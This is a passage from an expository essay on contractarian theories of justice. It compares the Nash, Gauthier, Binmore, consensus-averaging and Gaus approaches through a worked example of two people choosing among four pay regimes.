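So far, we have assumed that the two people get nothing if they fail to agree. The next table varies what they get without an agreement and applies both rules to the fixed list. A person refuses any regime that gives him less than he would get without an agreement, and the table marks this with a dash.

| Payoffs without agreement (talented, less talented) | Product for B | Product for C | Product for D | Nash | Gauthier |
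|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 35 | 40 | 30 | C | C |
| 6, 0 | 5 | 16 | 18 | D | C |
| 0, 3 | 14 | 10 | – | B | B |
| 4, 4 | 3 | 0 | – | B | B |

The regimes and the people are the same in every row. If the talented person can fall back on 6, the Nash solution halves the less talented person's payoff from 4 to 2. If the less talented person can fall back on 3 and the talented person has nothing, it gives the less talented person 5. A formula therefore selects one regime only after someone specifies the disagreement point, and any advantage a person has at that point carries over into the agreement. Rawls objected that this rewards threat advantage.

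Gauthier's rule is less sensitive to the talented person's 6, and comparing it with an older model of bargaining shows why. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed that, at each step, whoever would lose the smaller fraction of their gain by giving in should make the next concession. Suppose the talented person proposes D and the less talented person proposes B. The talented person would lose 8 of his possible gain of 9 by giving in, and the less talented person would lose 3 of her 5. Her fraction is smaller, so she moves to C. Now he would lose 5 of 9 by giving in, about 56 per cent, and she would lose 2 of 4, or half. She therefore concedes again, and they agree on D, the Nash solution.

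Gauthier measures every concession from the original claims. On his measure, she would concede 3 of 5, or 60 per cent, at D, and he would concede 56 per cent at C, so they stop at C. Zeuthen's second comparison leaves out what she gave up when she dropped B. A self-interested bargainer has little reason to care about her opponent's past concessions, so on this point Zeuthen's model seems closer to what rational egoists would do, while Gauthier's measure is closer to how an arbitrator might think.

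If we allow lotteries, the two rules no longer agree exactly even when both people start from nothing. The Nash solution is still C, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes in a small chance of D and gives them about 10.9 and 3.6. When the talented person can fall back on 6, he does better under either rule. The Nash solution then gives them 13 and 2.8, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 11.9 and 3.3.

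#### Walking away and waiting

Binmore also distinguishes two kinds of disagreement, using the example of a wage negotiation. The exit point is what each side gets if somebody walks out for good and takes the best job or worker available elsewhere. The impasse point is what each side gets while the talks continue, for instance during a strike. Economists have traditionally put the disagreement point at exit. Binmore argues that, unless the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats, it belongs at impasse, and that the exit payoffs only rule out agreements worse than leaving.

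Suppose the talented person's 6 comes from a job abroad and neither person earns anything while they negotiate, so the disagreement point is zero for each. B, C and D all pay him more than 6, so his job abroad rules out only A, and the Nash solution is C. If he can instead earn 6 at home while they negotiate, the solution is D. To apply the formula, we therefore need to know both how much he would get and when he would get it.

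### The Lockean proviso

An unfair starting point is likely to make the outcome of bargaining unfair, as Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?*. Gauthier therefore refused to start from whatever people would have after a struggle without rules, as the economist James Buchanan did, or from the payoffs they could threaten one another with. He required the starting point to satisfy what he called the Lockean proviso, which says that nobody may better his own situation through interaction that worsens somebody else's. The name comes from Locke's condition that a person who takes land for himself must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

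Suppose each person could grow 3 units of food alone, but the talented one steals the other's crop. Without an agreement, he now has 6 and she has nothing. The Nash solution is then D, which gives her 2, less than the 3 she would have had without the theft. Under the proviso, she gets her crop back and both start with 3, so she refuses D. The product of their gains is 8 for B and 7 for C, so the Nash solution is B. Gauthier's rule also selects B, because B requires the talented person to concede 43 per cent, while C requires the less talented person to concede 50 per cent.

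But suppose he can grow 6 units alone, and she is too ill to grow anything. He has taken nothing from her, so the proviso leaves the starting point for bargaining at 6 and 0. The proviso doesn't compensate people for having less talent or worse health. Hardin, in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory of distributive justice partial because it covers only what people gain by working together, beyond what they could have produced alone.

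Rawls would object to this starting point too. According to Otsuka, Rawls contrasts his own baseline of equal division with people's actual situations in a society where luck has made property very unequal. If we put the disagreement point at equal pay, as in the last row of the table, both rules select B, the regime that Rawls favours, even though the parties know exactly who they are. This result depends on the equal starting point, and a talented person who could earn 6 alone would ask why he should bargain as if he had 4.

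The proviso raises a similar difficulty for Gauthier, because it looks like a moral rule and he wanted to derive morality from rational self-interest. He answers that a fair start is rational because people won't willingly keep an agreement that rewards predation. The woman whose crop was stolen has a reason to keep to D only while the thief can still rob her. If he wants her willing cooperation, he should first return what he took.

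This is a good reason for a thief who needs her cooperation and would find it hard to force her, but a poor one for a thief who can easily take her crop again next year. Against the second thief, she may do better by keeping to D, which gives her 2, than by refusing and getting nothing. Binmore finds Gauthier's criteria for the starting point ad hoc. He thinks the situation should make the starting point inevitable, and that each person must have a self-interested reason to keep an agreement, since nobody has explained what else would enforce it.

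### Does rationality require symmetry?

Suppose everyone accepts a disagreement point of zero each. The Nash solution then selects C, but only with the help of the symmetry axiom. Binmore explains that without it, the other axioms leave a whole family of solutions, each of which maximises

(x − d₁)ᵃ × (y − d₂)ᵇ

for some positive numbers a and b, which represent the two people's bargaining power. Only their ratio matters, and equal powers give the ordinary Nash solution. If the talented person has twice the power (a = 2, b = 1), the scores for B, C and D are 245, 400 and 450, and the solution is D. If the less talented person has twice the power, the scores are 175, 160 and 60, and the solution is B. We are back with the three regimes that unanimity could not choose between.

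Differences in bargaining power need not reflect differences in rationality or skill. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns making offers, and both prefer an early agreement to a late one. As the time between offers shrinks, the result approaches a weighted Nash solution in which the more impatient person has less power. If the less talented person has rent to pay, and so discounts the future at twice the talented person's rate, the talented person has twice the power and they agree on D.

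The philosopher John Thrasher argued in 2014 that this problem is fatal to both Gauthier's theory and theories of justice based on the Nash solution. Both need symmetry to get a unique agreement, but he says symmetry is a substantive constraint that doesn't follow from rationality. Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would agree on impartial terms, and if he has to add symmetry, he has assumed part of that impartiality.

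A simple game supports Thrasher. Suppose the two people name their demands simultaneously, and both get nothing if no regime satisfies both demands. If the talented person demands 15 and the less talented person demands 2, neither can do better by changing only his or her own demand. The same is true of 10 and 4, and of 7 and 5, so rationality in the sense of making a best response doesn't determine which pair they demand. Nash showed that a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible brings the result close to his solution, at least when lotteries are available. The outcome is then determinate for people who play this game under that kind of uncertainty, but Rubinstein's players are equally rational and can reach a different one.

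Theorists argued about the axiom long before Gauthier. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* traces the disagreement to Harsanyi, who derived the Nash solution from Zeuthen's model, and the economist Thomas Schelling.

Gauthier answers that the bargainers are equally rational, so nobody can expect another person to make a concession that he would not make himself in a similar position. Binmore replies that "concession" has changed its meaning, from a fraction of a person's possible gain to something a person does in circumstances equivalent to someone else's. Gauthier hasn't shown that two people's circumstances are equivalent whenever the fractions are equal.

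A defender of Gauthier could argue more simply. The symmetry axiom applies only when the two positions are exactly alike, so each person can make any argument for a larger share that the other can. This shows that neither has a stronger case, but not that they will gain equally, because rationality alone may not determine how they divide the gains. When two equally rational people meet at a narrow door, one has to go first, although neither has a better claim to do so.

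The defender could instead accept that symmetry is a moral assumption, and say that a person shouldn't get less from the basic principles of her society because she has rent to pay and can't wait. That is plausible, and it would keep most of Gauthier's theory intact as an account of fair terms. But Gauthier would then be ignoring a fact about the parties because it is a bad reason for giving one of them more, which is how Rawls justified hiding their talents. He would still have to explain why a person's lack of talent may reduce her share if her impatience may not. The Nash solution, which Gauthier came to prefer to his own in 1993, doesn't avoid this problem, since it also has symmetry as an axiom.

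## Binmore's model: bargaining while ignorant of one's role

The economist Ken Binmore tries to combine a veil of ignorance with a real bargain, which Rawls's parties know too little about themselves to strike. Gauthier's parties can bargain, but they know enough to profit from their talents. Binmore's two bargainers know a great deal about the two people in their society, but neither knows which of those people they are. He developed the model in several papers and in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), then condensed it in *Natural Justice* (2005).

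Binmore started from Harsanyi's version of the original position, in which each party has an equal chance of being anyone. In *Social Contract I*, Binmore (1989) identified three difficulties with it: why the bargaining should be symmetrical, where the parties' comparisons between people come from, and why anyone should keep to the agreement.

### John and Oskar

Binmore calls the two people Adam and Eve. In our example, Adam is the talented person and Eve the less talented one. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) names the players behind the veil John and Oskar, after the founders of game theory. John is really Adam and Oskar is really Eve, but they pretend not to know this, and each assumes he is equally likely to be either.

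In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), Binmore sets out what John and Oskar know behind the veil. They know which regimes are available and what Adam and Eve each want. Each also knows how he and the other player compare being Adam with being Eve. They forget which comparison came from Adam and which from Eve, since otherwise they could work out who they are. This veil is much thinner than Rawls's. John knows Adam's and Eve's actual tastes, so he doesn't need an index of primary goods.

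Rawls's parties choose one regime for everybody, regardless of who turns out to have which role. Binmore also allows agreements that name one regime for the case where John is Adam and another for the case where Oskar is Adam. This gives the players something to bargain over. John would most like D if he is Adam and B if he is Eve, which would give him either 15 or 5. Oskar would most like B if John is Adam and D if John is Eve.

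| Agreement | Regime if John is Adam | Regime if Oskar is Adam | John expects | Oskar expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's favourite | D | B | 10 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Oskar's favourite | B | D | 4.5 | 10 | 45 |
| B either way | B | B | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| C either way | C | C | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| D either way | D | D | 8.5 | 8.5 | 72.25 |

If both get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution (the agreement with the highest product of gains) is D either way. The players' positions are symmetric, so the solution gives them equal expectations, and D makes those expectations as high as possible. When the veil lifts, John turns out to be Adam, so Adam gets 15 and Eve gets 2.

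More generally, suppose both players multiply Adam's payoff by a weight U and Eve's by a weight V. They then agree on the regime with the highest value of

U × Adam's payoff + V × Eve's payoff

This is a weighted utilitarian outcome. If John and Oskar use different weights, the bargain still has a solution, but Binmore's chapter gives no simple formula for it.

So these players do bargain, in the sense that they want different agreements, but the symmetry of their positions settles the conflict. Gauthier had trouble justifying that symmetry. The veil helps justify it because a player who doesn't know whether he is the patient person or the one with rent to pay can't use patience to hold out for more.

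### Another toss of the coin

The agreement on D needs somebody to hold Eve to it. Binmore imagines a philosopher-king who has no goods of his own to hand out but can enforce whatever the players agree. A modern government can play this part if we treat it as all-powerful and benign. The argument fails because officials have interests of their own and nobody stands outside a society to enforce its constitution. Harsanyi appealed instead to moral commitment, and Rawls to a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, considers both wishful thinking.

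Without a philosopher-king, people have to police their agreements themselves, which they can do if they deal with one another repeatedly. Binmore gives the example of the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones without written contracts because they shut out anyone they suspect of cheating. According to the folk theorem of game theory, people who are patient and can watch one another can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than he would get if the others punished him as severely as they could. If the worst punishment leaves a person with nothing, Adam and Eve can sustain all four regimes, and they still have to choose one.

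Binmore treats the original position as a method of choosing and argues that the method must be self-policing too. Suppose the players have agreed on D and an imaginary coin gives Oskar Eve's role. He gets 2, but another toss would be worth 8.5 to him on average, so he asks for one. Whoever loses the next toss will do the same. Under B, the loser gets 5 and expects 6 from another toss, so the loser would also ask for one. So the players can settle only on an agreement that gives each of them the same payoff however the coin falls.

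When the players share the weights U and V, this requires

U × Adam's gain = V × Eve's gain

where gains are measured from what the two would get without an agreement. Binmore calls this the egalitarian solution. If the available payoffs vary smoothly, and one person can always gain a little when the other gives something up, it is the same as making the smaller weighted gain as large as possible. That is Rawls's difference principle applied to weighted gains, although nobody in the model is especially cautious. Binmore says that this vindicates Rawls's intuition, "but at a very heavy cost", because the argument denies that we have any natural duties.

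With equal weights, the smaller payoff is largest under B, which is the regime Rawls favours. On our short list, however, the result is only approximate. B pays 7 and 5, so the loser would still want another toss. Only A pays both people the same, and both prefer B. For B to pass the test, Adam would have to give up 2 of his 7 units, leaving 5 each, which would still improve on A.

The argument also assumes that either player can insist on a new toss. If both had to consent, the winner under D would refuse and D would stand. The coin is also imaginary. Eve has been Eve all along, and if Adam won't reconsider, her alternative to 2 may be nothing. Letting either person reopen the question makes sense as a description of a custom of fairness that anyone may appeal to at any time, but it makes less sense as a prediction of what Adam would accept.

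Binmore's own example of the rules selecting different outcomes is the Meeting Game, which Ślepowroński reproduces in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*. Adam and Eve must agree on one of ten places to meet. If they fail, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. With equal weights, the egalitarian solution is the sixth place (28 and 26), where each gains 24. The Nash solution is the seventh (34 and 22), and the eighth has the highest total (40 and 18). Our regimes B, C and D follow the same pattern as these three places.

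### Whose units count?

So far we have assumed that a 5 for Adam is as good as a 5 for Eve. The usual way of measuring utility doesn't support this assumption. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, illustrates the method by measuring how much David Hume would value scratching his finger. We offer Hume lottery tickets that win everything or lose everything, and raise the chance of winning until he prefers a ticket to scratching his finger. If he switches at 75 per cent, scratching his finger is worth 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the zero and the unit are as arbitrary as they are for temperature, so we can't tell from the 75 whether Hume would enjoy it more than somebody else would.

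We can therefore multiply all of Eve's payoffs by 4 without changing anything about her preferences.

| Regime | Original payoffs | Lower payoff | Total | Product | Payoffs with Eve's multiplied by 4 | Lower payoff | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4, 16 | 4 | 20 | 64 |
| B | 7, 5 | 5 | 12 | 35 | 7, 20 | 7 | 27 | 140 |
| C | 10, 4 | 4 | 14 | 40 | 10, 16 | 10 | 26 | 160 |
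| D | 15, 2 | 2 | 17 | 30 | 15, 8 | 8 | 23 | 120 |

The maximin choice changes from B to C, and the option with the highest total changes from D to B. The Nash solution with disagreement at zero stays at C because it is scale invariant. So a party who wants to use maximin or the highest total has to know which scale is right, and she cannot learn this from Adam's or Eve's own choices.

Binmore gets the missing scale from what he calls empathetic preferences. Adam's preference for wearing a fig leaf over eating an apple is a personal preference. An empathetic preference compares being one person with being another, as when somebody would rather be Adam with a fig leaf than Eve with an apple. He has to imagine Eve's life with her tastes, not his own. If he does this perfectly, he will rank her prospects exactly as she does, so his scale for her life can differ from hers only in its zero and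 its unit. Harsanyi showed that his empathetic preferences then reduce to a rate of exchange between Adam's units and Eve's. If he sets both scales to zero at the outcome without agreement, and is indifferent between being Adam with 10 units and Eve with 4, he counts each of Eve's units as 2.5 of Adam's.

Setting U at 1 and varying V shows how much depends on this rate. The weighted total is highest under D when V is below 2.5, under C when it is between 2.5 and 3, and under B when it is above 3. The smaller of the two weighted gains is largest under B when V is below 1.75, under C when it is between 1.75 and 5, and under D when it is above 5. A higher weight for Eve therefore helps her if the players maximise the total but hurts her if they equalise gains, because they then count even a small gain to her as a large one.

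Some experimental evidence supports the second rule. Psychologists have found that people call a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to his worth, which may mean status, effort, merit or need. Binmore points out that this is the same equation as the egalitarian solution, with worth as the inverse of the weight. The match would be stronger evidence if we fixed the measure of worth in advance, since almost any division looks proportional if we can choose the measure afterwards. Binmore acknowledges that the psychologists have no theory of how worth should vary with the situation.

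### Where the weights come from

Each player's empathetic preferences give him his own rate of exchange, but the results above require John and Oskar to have the same one. Harsanyi met this requirement by assuming a thicker veil of ignorance, behind which the parties also forget their empathetic preferences and have to form new ones. Because they are equally rational and in the same situation, they form the same ones. Binmore asks how ordinary people could know what those preferences would be, and why we should adopt them in place of our own. He says that asking someone to make interpersonal comparisons without the help of her culture is like "inviting someone to participate in a pole-vault competition without a pole."

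He therefore lets his players keep the empathetic preferences they grew up with, and explains how people came to have them. His explanation starts with sharing food. Vampire bats die if they go several nights without blood, so a bat that has fed shares with a hungry roostmate, which is likely to return the favour. Human foragers had a similar reason to share. Before a day's hunting, neither of two foragers knows who will find food, so each has to imagine being in either position. In the original position, a player has to imagine being somebody else instead of his own unlucky future self. Binmore suggests that people learned to do this within the family, where biology determines how much weight to give each relative's interests. Under a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, an animal should count a full cousin's survival and reproduction as worth an eighth of its own, since that is the chance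 that they share a particular gene. When people began to treat strangers as honorary relatives, they needed weights for them too, and those came from custom.

In Binmore's account, children pick up their society's weights by imitating the people around them, and people tend to imitate those who do well. The weights keep changing until they reach what he calls an empathy equilibrium. His test for such an equilibrium is that nobody would gain in the original position by deceiving everyone about her empathetic preferences.

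Binmore reports that at a symmetric equilibrium of this kind, with or without a philosopher-king, Adam and Eve get exactly what the Nash solution would have given them in face-to-face bargaining. For our two people, the Nash solution is C, which gives Adam 10 and Eve 4. When V is 2.5, their weighted gains under C are equal, and C ties with D for the highest weighted total, at 20. By then people who compare the two places judge that Eve does as well with 4 as Adam does with 10, so C seems to them an equal division. Binmore had remarked in 1988 that conservatives need not be distressed by his "egalitarian" conclusions once they learned how he defined what gets split equally.

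### What the veil adds

Binmore accepts this consequence, writing that social evolution will "leach out all moral content from the device of the original position." He expects this to happen in the "medium run", a period long enough for empathetic preferences to change but too short for personal tastes to change. Over that period, the veil makes no difference to what anybody gets.

It can still make a difference in the short run, while the weights are fixed. Suppose an invention adds two regimes, one paying Adam 12 and Eve 5, the other paying them 20 and 4. Face to face they would agree on the second, because its product is 80 and the first regime's is 60. But people still count each of Eve's units as 2.5 of Adam's. The first regime's weighted gains are 12 and 12.5, and the second's are 20 and 10, so people who equalise gains choose the first. Eve gets 5 for a while. If the new regimes remain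 available, her weight drifts up towards 5, and once it passes 3 people find the second regime fairer and she goes back to 4. (People who maximise the weighted total would choose the second regime straight away.)

According to Binmore, the purpose of fairness is to let people move quickly to a new arrangement without a damaging fight over who gains most. He thinks we use it all the time in small matters, such as who washes the dishes or who goes through a door first, and hardly notice.

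In the discussion printed with Binmore's lecture, the social scientist Robert Sugden doubts that people use anything so elaborate. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrives first usually goes first. Each follows this rule because he expects the other to, and both think it unfair to break it. Nobody has to imagine being the other driver or bargain with him behind a veil. Binmore agrees that most social norms develop gradually like this, but he thinks fairness norms are special and that Rawls and Harsanyi noticed something real about how they work.

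The philosopher Brian Skyrms also does without the veil. In his chapter of the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, two people claim shares of a cake and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. If people copy successful strategies, a population that always claims half is stable, because anyone who claims more gets nothing and anyone who claims less gets less. Equal division can therefore spread without an original position, but it isn't guaranteed. A population in which half the people claim two-thirds and half claim one-third is also stable against changes in that mix, and everyone in it averages only a third of a cake.

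Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves, so he has to claim that early foragers could watch one another well enough to enforce cooperation. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) argues that this makes it hard to explain why intuitions about justice evolved at all. Binmore's account of how people choose among arrangements partly answers this, because people who can enforce an arrangement through punishment still need to settle on the same one.

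#### Taking the weights from culture

The most important objection concerns the weights, because nothing in the description of John and Oskar's situation determines V. Suppose two societies have the same people, tastes and regimes, but custom sets V at 1 in the first and at 2.5 in the second. People who equalise gains will choose B in the first and C in the second. The model therefore gives a determinate outcome only once we know the value of V that custom has set.

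Binmore could reply that the weights are not arbitrary in the medium run, since they settle wherever they reproduce the Nash solution. This makes the outcome determinate but not impartial, because the Nash solution depends on what each person would get without an agreement. If Adam's fallback improves, people will eventually come to see a larger share for him as fair. The veil prevents him from using his advantage during the bargain, but the advantage has already influenced the weights that he and Eve bring to it, so Rawls's complaint about threat advantage applies here too.

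Binmore replies that he is describing how fairness works, and that neither he nor anyone else has the authority to say how it ought to work. He holds that fairness evolved to balance power and was never a substitute for it, so the weights will reflect who has power in a society whether we like it or not. People won't agree to a reform on grounds of fairness if it seems unfair by their own customs. He asks what anyone would have gained by calling for the abolition of slavery in ancient times, when even Aristotle thought that barbarians were natural slaves. In his view, a reformer should find out which changes are feasible before asking which is best.

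This is sensible advice about what a reformer can achieve in the short term, but it is a poor answer to a slave who asks whether the arrangement is just, because the weights come from the very customs she objects to. It also treats moral argument as useless until a society is ready for it, although argument may help make people ready.

Binmore wants reform, and he hopes people will apply the fairness they use for small problems to large ones. Ślepowroński thinks that even if Binmore's theory is true, it may work against this hope. He gives two reasons. Binmore warns that these norms evolved for small-scale problems, and he doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, which may do better in a large society. Ślepowroński would keep Binmore's fairness as one method among several, with none taking priority over the others.

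## Disagreement that remains when the parties do not know who they are

Rawls's parties agree because they all reason alike. If they still did not know their places in society but differed in caution or values, they could disagree even though none of them could favour herself.

### Three attitudes to risk

Suppose that three parties, Ruth, Sam and Tess, must choose among the four regimes, and none of them knows who will be talented. Each gives a regime the score

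w × better payoff + (1 − w) × worse payoff

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much attention the party pays to the better place. Decision theorists call this rule the Hurwicz criterion. A party with w at 0 follows maximin, and one with w at 0.5 ranks the regimes as if she had an equal chance of either place.

| Regime | Ruth (w = 0) | Sam (w = 0.27) | Tess (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
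| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5.54 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5.62 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 5.51 | 8.5 |

Ruth chooses B, Sam chooses C and Tess chooses D. They all prefer B to A, so they can discard A, but they can't unanimously discard anything else. The two people who knew exactly who they were got no further than this.

None of the three has obviously made a mistake. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a growing number of decision theorists think that rationality permits different attitudes to risk. Two rational people may then choose differently even if they value every outcome the same way.

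The parties could vote. If they compare the regimes two at a time, C beats B and D by two votes to one. But Rawls requires unanimity, so majority rule and the type of vote are further assumptions. If each party names a favourite, B, C and D get one vote each. With nine parties, of whom four reason like Ruth, two like Sam and three like Tess, B gets the most first choices, but in pairwise votes C still beats B by five to four and D by six to three.

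Comparing the regimes in pairs also means that the party with the middle value of w decides the outcome. Sam picks C only because his w falls in the narrow range between 0.25 and about 0.29. If it were 0.2, he and Ruth would outvote Tess and choose B, and if it were 0.3, he and Tess would choose D.

Vetoes don't settle the disagreement either. *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* compares two kinds of veto for a society whose members evaluate incomes differently. If each member may veto the acceptance of an income distribution, the society ranks distributions by their lowest income. If each may instead veto its rejection, the society ranks them by their geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes. If we read our payoffs as incomes, the first society picks B, and the second picks C, where the product is 40. The members are equally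 ignorant in both societies, which differ only in the kind of veto.

### Disagreement without self-interest

Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues distinguish interested from disinterested disagreement in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2014). The talented person who wants D and the less talented person who wants B have an interested disagreement, because each wants what is best for themselves. A disagreement is disinterested if it would persist even if neither side stood to gain. For example, two trustees of a scholarship fund may disagree about whether to reward need or achievement, even though neither has a child who could apply.

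The veil removes interested disagreement, but it makes no difference to the trustees, who weren't trying to favour themselves in the first place.

Muldoon and colleagues argue that the disagreements that remain behind the veil also have a different structure and so need a different kind of solution. The talented person could offer to share some of his 15 if the other accepts D, but one trustee can't pay the other to change her mind, because the money has no bearing on who deserves the scholarship. A disagreement point is also hard to specify for the trustees, since neither loses anything personally if they fail to agree.

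Removing self-interest doesn't always bring people closer to agreement. Our two self-interested people could agree to discard A, because both did better under B. But suppose a party thinks a gap between people is unjust in itself, and subtracts the whole gap from the lower payoff. She scores A at 4 and B at 3, so she wants to keep A. She isn't envious, since she doesn't know which side of the gap she will be on.

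The dispute between Ruth and Tess could be of either kind. Ruth may dread ending up with 2 herself, in which case she has a personal stake even though she doesn't know her place. Or she may think it wrong to impose a gamble like D on other people. Tess could reply that too much caution also wrongs people, by denying them the chance of a much better life. On this second reading, they disagree about how cautious a society should be, and a consensus model might suit that sort of disagreement.

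### Averaging with respect

In the standard consensus model, which the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed, each person states her view as a number. She then weights everyone's view, including her own, according to how much she respects that person's judgement, with the weights adding up to 1. She replaces her number with the weighted average, the others do the same, and they repeat the process with the new numbers.

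Suppose that Ruth, Sam and Tess each give half the weight to their own view and a quarter to each of the others. Ruth's new number is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1925

The table shows the values of w after each round and the regime that each person would choose.

| Round | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (B) | 0.27 (C) | 0.5 (D) |
| 1 | 0.193 (B) | 0.260 (C) | 0.318 (D) |
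| 2 | 0.241 (B) | 0.258 (C) | 0.272 (C) |
| 3 | 0.253 (C) | 0.257 (C) | 0.260 (C) |

After three rounds they all choose C, and further rounds bring all three numbers to about 0.257, without anyone forcing a concession or outvoting the others.

The model assumes that in every round the parties respect one another enough to give each other's views some weight, either directly or through somebody else they respect. The argument for this is that a person who claims to respect your judgement but doesn't move towards it at all is treating it as worthless.

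The weights determine what the parties agree on. If everybody gives half the weight to Ruth's view and a quarter to each of the others, they agree at once on 0.1925, and therefore on B. If everybody gives half to Tess's view, they agree on 0.3175, and therefore on D. On a factual question, we might give more weight to people who have been right in the past. It is harder to say what would make someone a better judge of how cautious a society should be, and people who disagree about caution may well disagree about that too.

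A stubborn party also has a great advantage. Suppose Ruth gives all the weight to her own view, while Sam and Tess divide theirs as before. Ruth stays at 0 and the other two move towards her until all three choose B. If Tess is stubborn instead, they all end up at 0.5 and choose D, and if Ruth and Tess are both stubborn, there is no consensus. A defender of the model can say that the weights should express sincere respect, and that disinterested people have no selfish reason to misreport them. But people are also stubborn about moral convictions, and someone who is certain that D is unjust may sincerely see no reason to give Tess's view any weight.

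Averaging also requires the parties to describe their disagreement in the same terms. Ruth and Tess can do this because they differ only over the value of w. No value of w expresses the view of the party who objects to gaps as such, so the others would first have to accept that the size of the gap matters.

### Gaus's eligible set

The philosopher Gerald Gaus did not expect people with different values to reach a single view. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he asked which rules of social morality they could all accept given their own values. Social morality is his term for the rules that people demand one another follow and blame one another for breaking. In his *Précis* of the book, Gaus describes morality as authoritarian if some people simply have to obey others. Morality avoids this only if each person has her own reasons to accept its rules.

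Gaus tests proposed rules on "Members of the Public", mildly idealised versions of real people who reason well from their own values. Lister (2011) points out in a review of *The Order of Public Reason* that these Members are not behind a veil. Gaus does, however, restrict what they may propose. A rule must be general, people must be able to know and understand it, and it must not threaten anyone's basic good. It must also be reversible, meaning that a Member can't support it only because she knows she will be in the privileged position.

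Reversibility has some of the effect of a veil, because a talented Member who favours D must be prepared to live under it in either place. But Members need not imagine having somebody else's values, so Tess can go on supporting D without considering how it would look to someone as cautious as Ruth.

Each Member then ranks the proposals in pairs and compares them with having no rule on the matter, which Gaus calls "blameless liberty" and treats as the default. A proposal is ineligible if any Member would rather have no rule. From the proposals that remain, Gaus removes any that every Member ranks below the same alternative. The rest form the optimal eligible set.

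Gaus evaluates individual rules, not whole economic systems, but we can treat each regime as a rule about pay. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess are the Members, and having no rule would leave each of them with 3. Ruth rejects D because its worse payoff is 2, less than the 3 she would get with no rule. All three prefer B to A, which eliminates A and leaves B and C in the optimal eligible set.

The default affects the set much as a disagreement point affects a bargain. If having no rule gave each person nothing, D would stay in the set. If it gave each person 4.5, Ruth would reject C as well, and only B would be left. A single Member who thought that pay was nobody else's business could reject all four regimes and leave the set empty. Gaus accepts this because he thinks having a rule needs justification but having none does not. But Members who prefer few rules can then block much of what the others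 want, so it is no surprise that Gaus ends up defending a state with a far more limited agenda than today's.

Gaus has two ways to reduce the number of disputes. Members can set aside their other values and ask what they want as people who make their own choices. According to Lister, Gaus thinks this supports freedom of thought and rights against coercion and deception, but not a strong right to material help, because Members who believe in desert will refuse to help people they consider undeserving. Members can also give each person authority over a sphere of life, such as her religion or her property, so that they don't need a common answer. Neither method settles the choice between B and C, since the two people live under the same pay scheme.

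#### How a society settles on one rule

To choose from the eligible set, Gaus relies on the advantages of following the same rule as everybody else. He doesn't use bargaining or voting, because such procedures can be set up in many ways and Members will disagree about which is best.

For example, suppose that following a rule is worth a person's score for it multiplied by the share of people who follow it. If 60 per cent of people happen to start with B, Tess gets 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 from following B and 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 from following C. Although she scores C higher, she switches to B, as do others like her. If 60 per cent start with C, Ruth gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 from C and 5 × 0.4 = 2 from B, so she switches to C. Either way, everybody soon follows the same rule.

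Gaus holds that no rule in the optimal eligible set is better than another from an impartial point of view, but that once people converge on one, it becomes the uniquely justified rule for their society. People can therefore share a moral order while disagreeing about which one would be ideal.

This explains how a society can end up with one rule without any agreement on how to choose it. But the outcome is determinate only when we add the society's history to the description of the Members. Relying on history seems harmless for a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but it is harder to accept for pay, especially when D is in the set. The less talented person would then get 2 instead of 5 because of where other people happened to start. Gaus can answer that she is still better off than with no rule, but she could say that about B too.

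Lister asks why the argument should apply only to moral rules. If history can justify one rule among several, it might also justify one democratic procedure among several, and the society could then vote on B and C. Ganghof goes further in *Does public reason require super-majoritarian democracy?*, arguing from Gaus's own work that only a majoritarian or similarly neutral procedure could be conclusively justified. *Aggregating out of Indeterminacy* defends using social choice theory, which studies rules for combining people's rankings. A simple majority vote between B and C would pick C. If D is also an option, our nine parties would still have to decide whether to count first choices or compare the regimes in pairs.

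### Muldoon's temporary bargains

Ryan Muldoon, one of the philosophers behind the consensus proposal, later returned to bargaining in *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016). The book replaces the single impartial viewpoint with what he calls "the view from everywhere", which brings together many people's perspectives. The parties know who they are and what they value, so they again have something to trade.

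A perspective in Muldoon's sense includes the categories a person uses as well as her values. Frazer (2017) repeats Muldoon's supermarket example in a review of *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*. A vegan sorts the food by whether it contains animal products, an observant Jew by whether it is kosher, and a dieter by its calories. None of these is the correct way to sort food, but someone arranging the shelves should ask all three people.

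People with different perspectives can often make deals because they value different things. Scott, in a symposium on *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, describes a follower of traditional Lakota beliefs who cares a great deal about keeping climbers away from a sacred site at Devil's Tower in Wyoming during rituals, and much less about the right to preach in public. She would gladly make concessions on some other public good if the climbers stayed away, and the two sides wouldn't have to agree on why the site matters, but a uniform scheme of rights doesn't allow the exchange.

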